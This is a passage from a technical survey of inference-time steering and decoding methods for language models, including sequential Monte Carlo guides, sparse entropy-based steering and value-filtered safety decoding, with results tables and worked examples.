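The true reward replaces the guide's estimate at the last token, and the output approaches the target distribution as K grows, even if the guide's earlier estimates were wrong. If the base model is the proposal and three candidate tokens have chances of success of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a particle with the third token gets nine times the weight of one with the first.

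The proposal can also be ordinary tokenwise steering. The weight then becomes Σ π_ref(z | s) · Â(s, z) / Â(s), which is always 1 if the scores are consistent. Resampling therefore corrects the inconsistencies that make errors accumulate. With the guide that overrates *a*, a particle ending in *a* gets a weight of 0.95 at the next step and one ending in *b* gets 1.05, so resampling gradually removes texts with too many *a*'s.

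Zhao and colleagues propose training the guide with contrastive twist learning, which minimises the KL divergence, at every length, from the target's distribution over prefixes to the one the guide implies. Each update raises the scores of prefixes of target samples and lowers those of prefixes that the guide currently favours. The training text therefore comes from the distribution on which the guide must be accurate for Rohatgi and colleagues' second theorem to apply. When exact target samples are too rare to collect, the method uses its own samples, weighted by their true rewards.

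Zhao and colleagues compared training methods by steering token by token, without resampling, and estimating the KL divergence from the resulting distribution to the target. They used a 33-million-parameter story model for toxic stories and for filling in missing text, and GPT-2 Medium for one-star reviews. Lower is better:

| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Missing text |
|---|---|---|---|
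| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.9 |
| Soft Q-learning (a Bellman loss) | 1.52 | 0.94 | 31.4 |
| SIXO (classifies target against base-model prefixes) | 1.71 | 0.73 | 20.3 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 1.01 | 60.9 |
| DPG (fine-tuning towards target samples) | 1.09 | 0.72 | 13.3 |
| PPO (fine-tuning) | 0.98 | 1.04 | 19.4 |

FUDGE's loss gave the worst guide on all three tasks. The best guide on each task came from contrastive twist learning or SIXO, the two methods that learn from target prefixes. The losses also differ in other ways, so the choice of prefixes may not fully explain the results.

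In a separate test, the goal was to generate stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Plain rejection can need hundreds of thousands of samples for this. Resampling with the base model as the proposal eventually came close to the target distribution. Tokenwise steering with the same guide came close with far fewer particles, and adding resampling then made no difference because the well-trained guide left little to correct.

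### Follow-ups in 2026

Two later papers prove guarantees for sequential Monte Carlo. In one of them, *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) measure the guide's Bellman error, the amount by which a prefix's score differs from the average score one step later. If this error is at most about 1/T for a response of T steps, the computation needed grows polynomially with T instead of exponentially. The threshold makes sense because T errors of a factor 1 + 1/T multiply to no more than about 2.7. They also prove that guiding a single response without correction cannot be made arbitrarily accurate unless the guide is perfect.

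*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total variation distance by H · √(C(D + 1)/K), where C is the largest factor by which the target raises any token's probability, and D measures the guide's error, again averaged over the target's prefixes. The particles can run in parallel, so the time grows with H, whereas VGB must take its steps in sequence and its time grows with H². With a perfect guide, a single steered response would be exact, but the standard algorithm still needs about √H particles. Adding rejection sampling at each step fixes this.

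Other work changes the sampler or extends it to new kinds of model. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB is a special case of a more general random walk that can return to earlier states. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) follows resampling with random revisions to restore variety among the particles, and needs no trained guide. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applies backtracking to language models that fill in tokens in any order, by masking tokens again instead of deleting the last one. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends backtracking to image generation and planning. It reports that guide errors can slow the walk, and that the computation needed for scoring can cancel the gains when little computation is available.

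Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB at a much smaller scale than a full chat model. Their largest base model had half a billion parameters and wrote at most 32 tokens. For a 512-token reply, H² is about 260,000 steps before constant factors. The theory also allows each step to add or delete a block of tokens instead of a single token. With 32-token blocks, H² falls to 256, but each step then requires generating and scoring whole blocks.

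The evidence on harder tasks comes from sequential Monte Carlo, tested on mathematics rather than chat. Golowich and colleagues ran it 100 times on each problem in Math500, and it beat best-of-32 on most of them with the same number of samples. But the guide's measured error did not predict the results, and less accurate guides often produced more correct answers. A theory of accurate sampling apparently does not explain the gains, and the cause remains an open question in their work.

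## Sparse Junction Steering and value-filtered decoding: intervening at only some tokens

VGB deletes bad tokens after the sampler has written them. Another way to limit the damage from an imperfect guide is to use it less often, since at most positions there is little uncertainty about the next token. The entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p log p, measures this uncertainty. It is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The earlier three-token example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, has an entropy of 1.03, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give only 0.15. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examined chains of thought and found that 80% of tokens had an entropy below 0.672, often because they finished a word, a formula or a piece of code.

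Steering a nearly certain token wastes computation if the guide agrees with the base model, and does harm if the guide is wrong. Suppose the base model gives the right word a probability of 0.99 and a wrong word 0.01. If the guide scores the wrong word 5 points too high, that word's probability rises to 60% at λ = 1.

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses the base model's uncertainty to decide when to intervene. The base model's top probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where an instruction-tuned model's first choice was not among the base model's top three. The method therefore lets a small tuned model write the next word whenever the base model's top probability falls below a threshold. With Llama 2 70B as the base and the 7-billion-parameter chat model as the guide, average accuracy on 11 tests rose from 33.8% to 57.9%,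 slightly above the 70-billion-parameter chat model's 56.7%. The small model supplied about 10% of the tokens.

### Sparse Junction Steering

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* applies this idea to steering with a value model. Before each token, the program computes the entropy of the base model's distribution. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the value model scores the ten most probable tokens and the program applies the usual tokenwise steering rule. Otherwise, the program samples from the base model.

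At almost every share of steered tokens, choosing positions by entropy gave better results than choosing them at random, near the start of the response, or by how far back the model's attention reaches. Steering only the first tokens was competitive on harmful requests but not on ordinary ones. An entropy threshold of about 1.0 worked best across models and goals, and the best share of steered tokens was usually between 20% and 80%. Harmful requests needed more steering because they made the base model less certain.

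### A loss on the average score

The value model learns from about 117,000 responses, most of them written by a variety of other models, each with a reward from a reward model. CD-FUDGE's loss compares every prefix's score with the final reward r. For a response of T tokens, Sparse Junction Steering compares only the average score with r:

[(1/T) Σ_t V(x, y_≤t) − r]²

If a four-token response has a reward of 2 and token scores of 0, 1, 3 and 4, this aggregate loss is zero, although the average squared error of the individual scores is 2.5. The researchers argue that a shared target makes the scores in a response nearly equal, while the aggregate loss lets them differ.

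However, the aggregate loss does not determine individual scores, much as training a reward model on whole responses does not determine its prefix scores. It does not favour the mean value either. If the mean values along a successful response are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, their average is 0.7, but the reward is 1. The trained scores are therefore not forecasts of the final reward, as CD-FUDGE's scores are.

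A further test supports this reading. The researchers inserted "Banana elephant purple." halfway through ordinary chat responses. With Qwen3-1.7B, the value model trained on the aggregate loss scored the inserted tokens 4.8 standard deviations below the rest of the response, compared with 1.3 for the model trained on the per-prefix loss. A forecast of the finished response's quality should stay low after the insertion, because the response will still contain it. A model whose scores recover immediately seems to be rating the latest token instead. It may still suit tokenwise steering, which only compares candidate tokens for one position.

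The ablation steered every token, so it tested the losses without the entropy rule. These are average rewards on 100 prompts from each of two sets, HEx-PHI (harmful requests) and AlpacaEval (ordinary instructions):

| Guide | Qwen3-1.7B, harmful | Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | Llama 3.2 1B, harmful | Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.5 | 1.8 | −21.2 | −18.0 |
| ARGS | −3.5 | −9.6 | −17.3 | −18.1 |
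| Value model, per-prefix loss | 13.0 | 3.1 | −6.4 | −12.4 |
| Value model, aggregate loss | 16.3 | 5.5 | −3.8 | −8.5 |

The aggregate loss raised scores by 2.4 to 3.9 points in every column. Both value models learned from the same data, so the loss probably explains the difference. The reward model used for scoring belongs to the same series as the one that supplied the training targets, which may inflate the gains over unguided decoding.

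### What sparse steering gained

GPT-4o's ratings, out of 10, are a more independent check on the full method:

| Base model and test | Unsteered | Every token steered | Sparse steering | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
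| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

Sparse steering did about as well as steering every token, and was clearly better only for Qwen3-4B on ordinary instructions. The steered Qwen models matched or beat their instruction-tuned versions, but the steered Llama model remained far behind its own. The researchers attribute this to the untuned Llama models' repetitive writing, which a guide that only reweights likely tokens cannot easily fix.

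The better-supported benefit is reduced computation. With ten candidates and a value model as large as the base model, steering every token adds about ten model passes per token, while steering a fifth of them adds about two on average. At that share, the method roughly matched best-of-8, which generates eight full responses. But best-of-8 was at a disadvantage because it used the value model to select its response. In the PPO-MCTS experiments, selecting this way lowered best-of-50's result by about 20 percentage points.

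Sparse steering can also improve the samples used in best-of-N, so fewer are needed. At matched quality, this cut the time for Qwen3-4B from 85 to 9 seconds, though keeping the value model loaded roughly doubled memory use.

### Value-filtered decoding: rejecting tokens below a threshold

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks every token but changes only those that look dangerous. For each token drawn from the base model, a value model estimates the probability that the finished response will be safe if the base model continues from there. The method keeps the token if the estimate is at least a threshold c. Otherwise it draws again, up to 40 candidates in all, and if none passes, it uses the one with the highest estimate.

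Suppose a good ending in the three-token example is a safe one, so the tokens' chances of a safe ending are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With c = 0.4, the filter removes the first token and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, keeping their ratio. With c = 0.05, it changes nothing, whereas exponential steering would shift all three probabilities. Among distributions that exclude every token whose chance is below c, the filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

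The value model is a small network that takes the base model's hidden state as input. The base model must already process each accepted token before predicting the next one, so checking that token adds little computation. For the training data, the base model generated 16 to 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B labelled them as safe or unsafe. As in FUDGE, every prefix gets the label of its full response.

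### A limit on disturbing safe responses

With exact values, the filter never lowers the expected safety of a response, and it disturbs only a limited share of the responses that would have been safe. The proof uses the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, which stay constant on average from token to token among responses that end safely. Because these odds are also non-negative, Ville's inequality implies that, among those responses, they reach k times their starting value with probability at most 1/k.

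Suppose 90% of the base model's responses to a prompt are safe, so the odds of an unsafe response start at 1/9. With c = 0.3, the filter acts once those odds exceed 7/3, which is 21 times their starting value. It therefore disturbs at most one in 21 safe responses, or 4.8%, however long the responses are.

This argument fails when the values are trained estimates, so Einbinder and colleagues set c from data. They collect safe base-model responses to held-out prompts, record the lowest score in each response, and choose c so that no more than about a fraction α of these scores fall below it. The filter then disturbs a safe response with probability at most α, even if the value model is poor, provided that new prompts resemble the held-out ones. A poor value model forces a lower threshold, which gives less protection. The limit α applies to the average over prompts, so the filter could disturb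 safe responses to some kinds of prompts, such as harmless questions about drugs, much more often than others.

The table gives results on the Anthropic dialogue data, where 84% of unsteered responses were harmless:

| Limit α | Responses unchanged (%) | Harmless (%) | Helpful (%) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 50.0 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 63.6 | 89.5 | 47.5 | 65 |
| 0.45 | 44.2 | 93.5 | 45.0 | 62 |
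| 0.65 | 31.4 | 96.0 | 43.0 | 57 |
| 0.85 | 12.8 | 96.0 | 42.0 | 45 |

The strictest limit did not improve safety. The filter changes few safe responses at that setting, so most of the 17% it changed must have been unsafe, which suggests that a low threshold often replaces one unsafe response with another. Moving to α = 0.45 raised harmlessness by about ten points and lowered helpfulness by five, a drop within the margin of error. The helpfulness judge also counted every refusal as unhelpful, including refusals to assist with crimes, so its scores were bound to fall somewhat.

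Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with exponential steering, ARGS and CARDS, using the same value model for all four. The filter's responses stayed much closer to the base model's. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar or somewhat better on two datasets and no better on the third, PKU-SafeRLHF. When they added noise to the value estimates, the filter was safer than exponential steering in 14 of 15 comparisons. But they ran exponential steering at λ = 0.2, which can change the relative odds of two tokens by at most 22%, so this method had little chance to improve safety.

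### Fixed intervals and gradient-chosen tokens

CARDS, from *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024), uses entropy to decide where to end each segment of text and check it with the reward model. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *STARS*, object that a model can be confidently wrong, and CARDS then lets the error continue. STARS checks the text every 15 or 30 tokens regardless of confidence and resamples rejected segments. It's a form of blockwise selection that keeps the first acceptable block.

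Equal-length segments also let a server process many requests in step, instead of making short segments wait for the longest. With 64 requests at once, STARS with 15-token segments generated 185 tokens per second and CARDS 120.5. Each rejection discarded 15 tokens with STARS and an average of 45.2 with CARDS. CARDS's segments averaged 18.4 tokens overall, so its long, high-confidence segments may have been rejected more often than the rest. However, CARDS did better on the main quality test. GPT-4o rated its responses at least as good as unsteered ones in 64.5% of comparisons for Llama 7B and 69.8% for Mistral 7B, compared with 60.2% and 64.5% for STARS.

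*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* uses uncertainty to divide the text into segments and to choose where to change it. The base model writes a segment until the entropy exceeds 1.5, or 2.0 on reasoning tasks. The method then uses the reward model's gradient to find a token that should raise the reward if placed at the start of the segment, inserts it there, and has the base model rewrite the rest of the segment. It generates up to eight versions and keeps the one with the highest reward.

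In the hardest test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's replies to harmful requests were made to start with "Sure, I can help with that." Without steering, 54.0% of the replies were unsafe. Best-of-64 reduced this to 34.3%, CARDS to 35.6% and the gradient method to 26.2%. In an ablation, removing the gradient raised the rate from 26.0% to 38.0%, so the choice of token mattered as well as the position. The method helped the smaller Llama 3.2 3B less, reducing its rate from 67.8% to 59.4%.

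The method was less effective when it intervened less often. On 100 harmful prompts, it inserted tokens at 9.7% of positions with a threshold of 1.5, and 26% of replies were unsafe. With a threshold of 2.0, it inserted tokens at 6.3% of positions, and 38% of replies were unsafe. The method was faster than best-of-64 on long reasoning answers, taking 367 minutes for 100 samples against 1,293, but slower on short chat replies, taking 252 minutes against 201.

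### When a confident token is the harmful one

Some evidence supports treating uncertainty as a warning sign. *Safety Instincts* (2025) found that entropy stays low throughout safe refusals and is higher and more variable when a model complies with a harmful request. But a model can also be uncertain about choices that matter little. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that in mathematical reasoning, the highest-entropy tokens are mostly routine terms such as "times" and formatting symbols.

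Entropy depends on how many plausible options there are, not on how much their consequences differ. With a threshold of 1.0, an even choice between "Sure" and "Sorry" would not trigger steering because its entropy is only 0.69, while an even choice among ten synonyms, with an entropy of 2.3, would trigger it unnecessarily. The value filter avoids this problem because it uses the predicted consequences directly.

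Ko, Lee and colleagues (*Cliff Tokens*, 2026) searched for the tokens at which mathematical solutions go wrong. They completed each solution 64 times from every position and marked any token after which the success rate fell by more than 0.1 plus a margin for noise. When they restarted Llama 3.1 8B's failed solutions to grade-school problems just before the first marked token, 60% of the answers were correct, compared with 23% when they restarted just after it. Depending on the model, 9% to 48% of the marked tokens had been given a probability of about 99%. This share was highest for Qwen3-8B and grew with model size in both families tested.

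The Bellman identity rules out reading these figures as evidence that an entropy rule can miss nearly half of the decisive errors. The success rate before a token is an average over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.99 can lower it by at most 0.01. Most of the apparent drops at such tokens are probably noise, which would cross the threshold about once in 360 tokens at a true success rate of one half. Consistent with this, when Ko and colleagues trained models to avoid marked tokens, the near-certain ones gave smaller gains than the others.

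The value of the prefix before a confident error thus already reflects that error. If an uncertain choice led there, an entropy rule could have intervened at that choice. Errors are harder to catch when the model is confidently wrong from the start. Suppose it continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" at a probability of 0.97 and "Canberra" at 0.02. The entropy is about 0.15, so sparse steering does not use its guide at that token.

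Checking more often only partly helps, because detecting the error does not make the right token more likely. STARS would reject the segment, but each new sample has only about a 2% chance of starting with "Canberra". A value filter trained on accuracy would find "Canberra" within 40 draws about 55% of the time. Steering the probabilities at every token can correct the error directly, but it has to rely on the guide at the tokens where the guide's errors do the most damage.
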